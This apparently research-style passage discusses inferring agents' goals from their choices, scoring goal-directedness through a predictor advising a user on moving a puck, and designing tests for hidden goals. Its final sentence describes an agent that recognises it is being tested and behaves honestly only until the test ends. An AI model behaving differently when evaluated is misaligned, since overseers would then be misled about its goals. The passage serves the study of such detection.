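Under plain conditioning, an agent that is optimistic about its luck behaves much like one that wants to win 5. Assuming it wants to win 5 predicts its choices fairly well, whereas assuming it wants a high expected return predicts them no better than chance.

The score also depends on what people do with a system's output. Suppose a predictor says whether a push or a flick is more likely to get the puck to the mark, and a user follows its advice. The user succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the advice is correct and 30 per cent when it is wrong, so a predictor that is always correct scores 1 bit for getting the puck to the mark, even if it has no goal of its own. If the user does the opposite of the advice, the same correct advice scores 0. An agent with the goal of getting the puck to the mark would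 change its advice to suit the user and score 1 bit in both cases.

A test for hidden goals should therefore measure how the system behaves with users who want different things. Even then, an agent that recognized it was being tested could give honest advice until the test ended.
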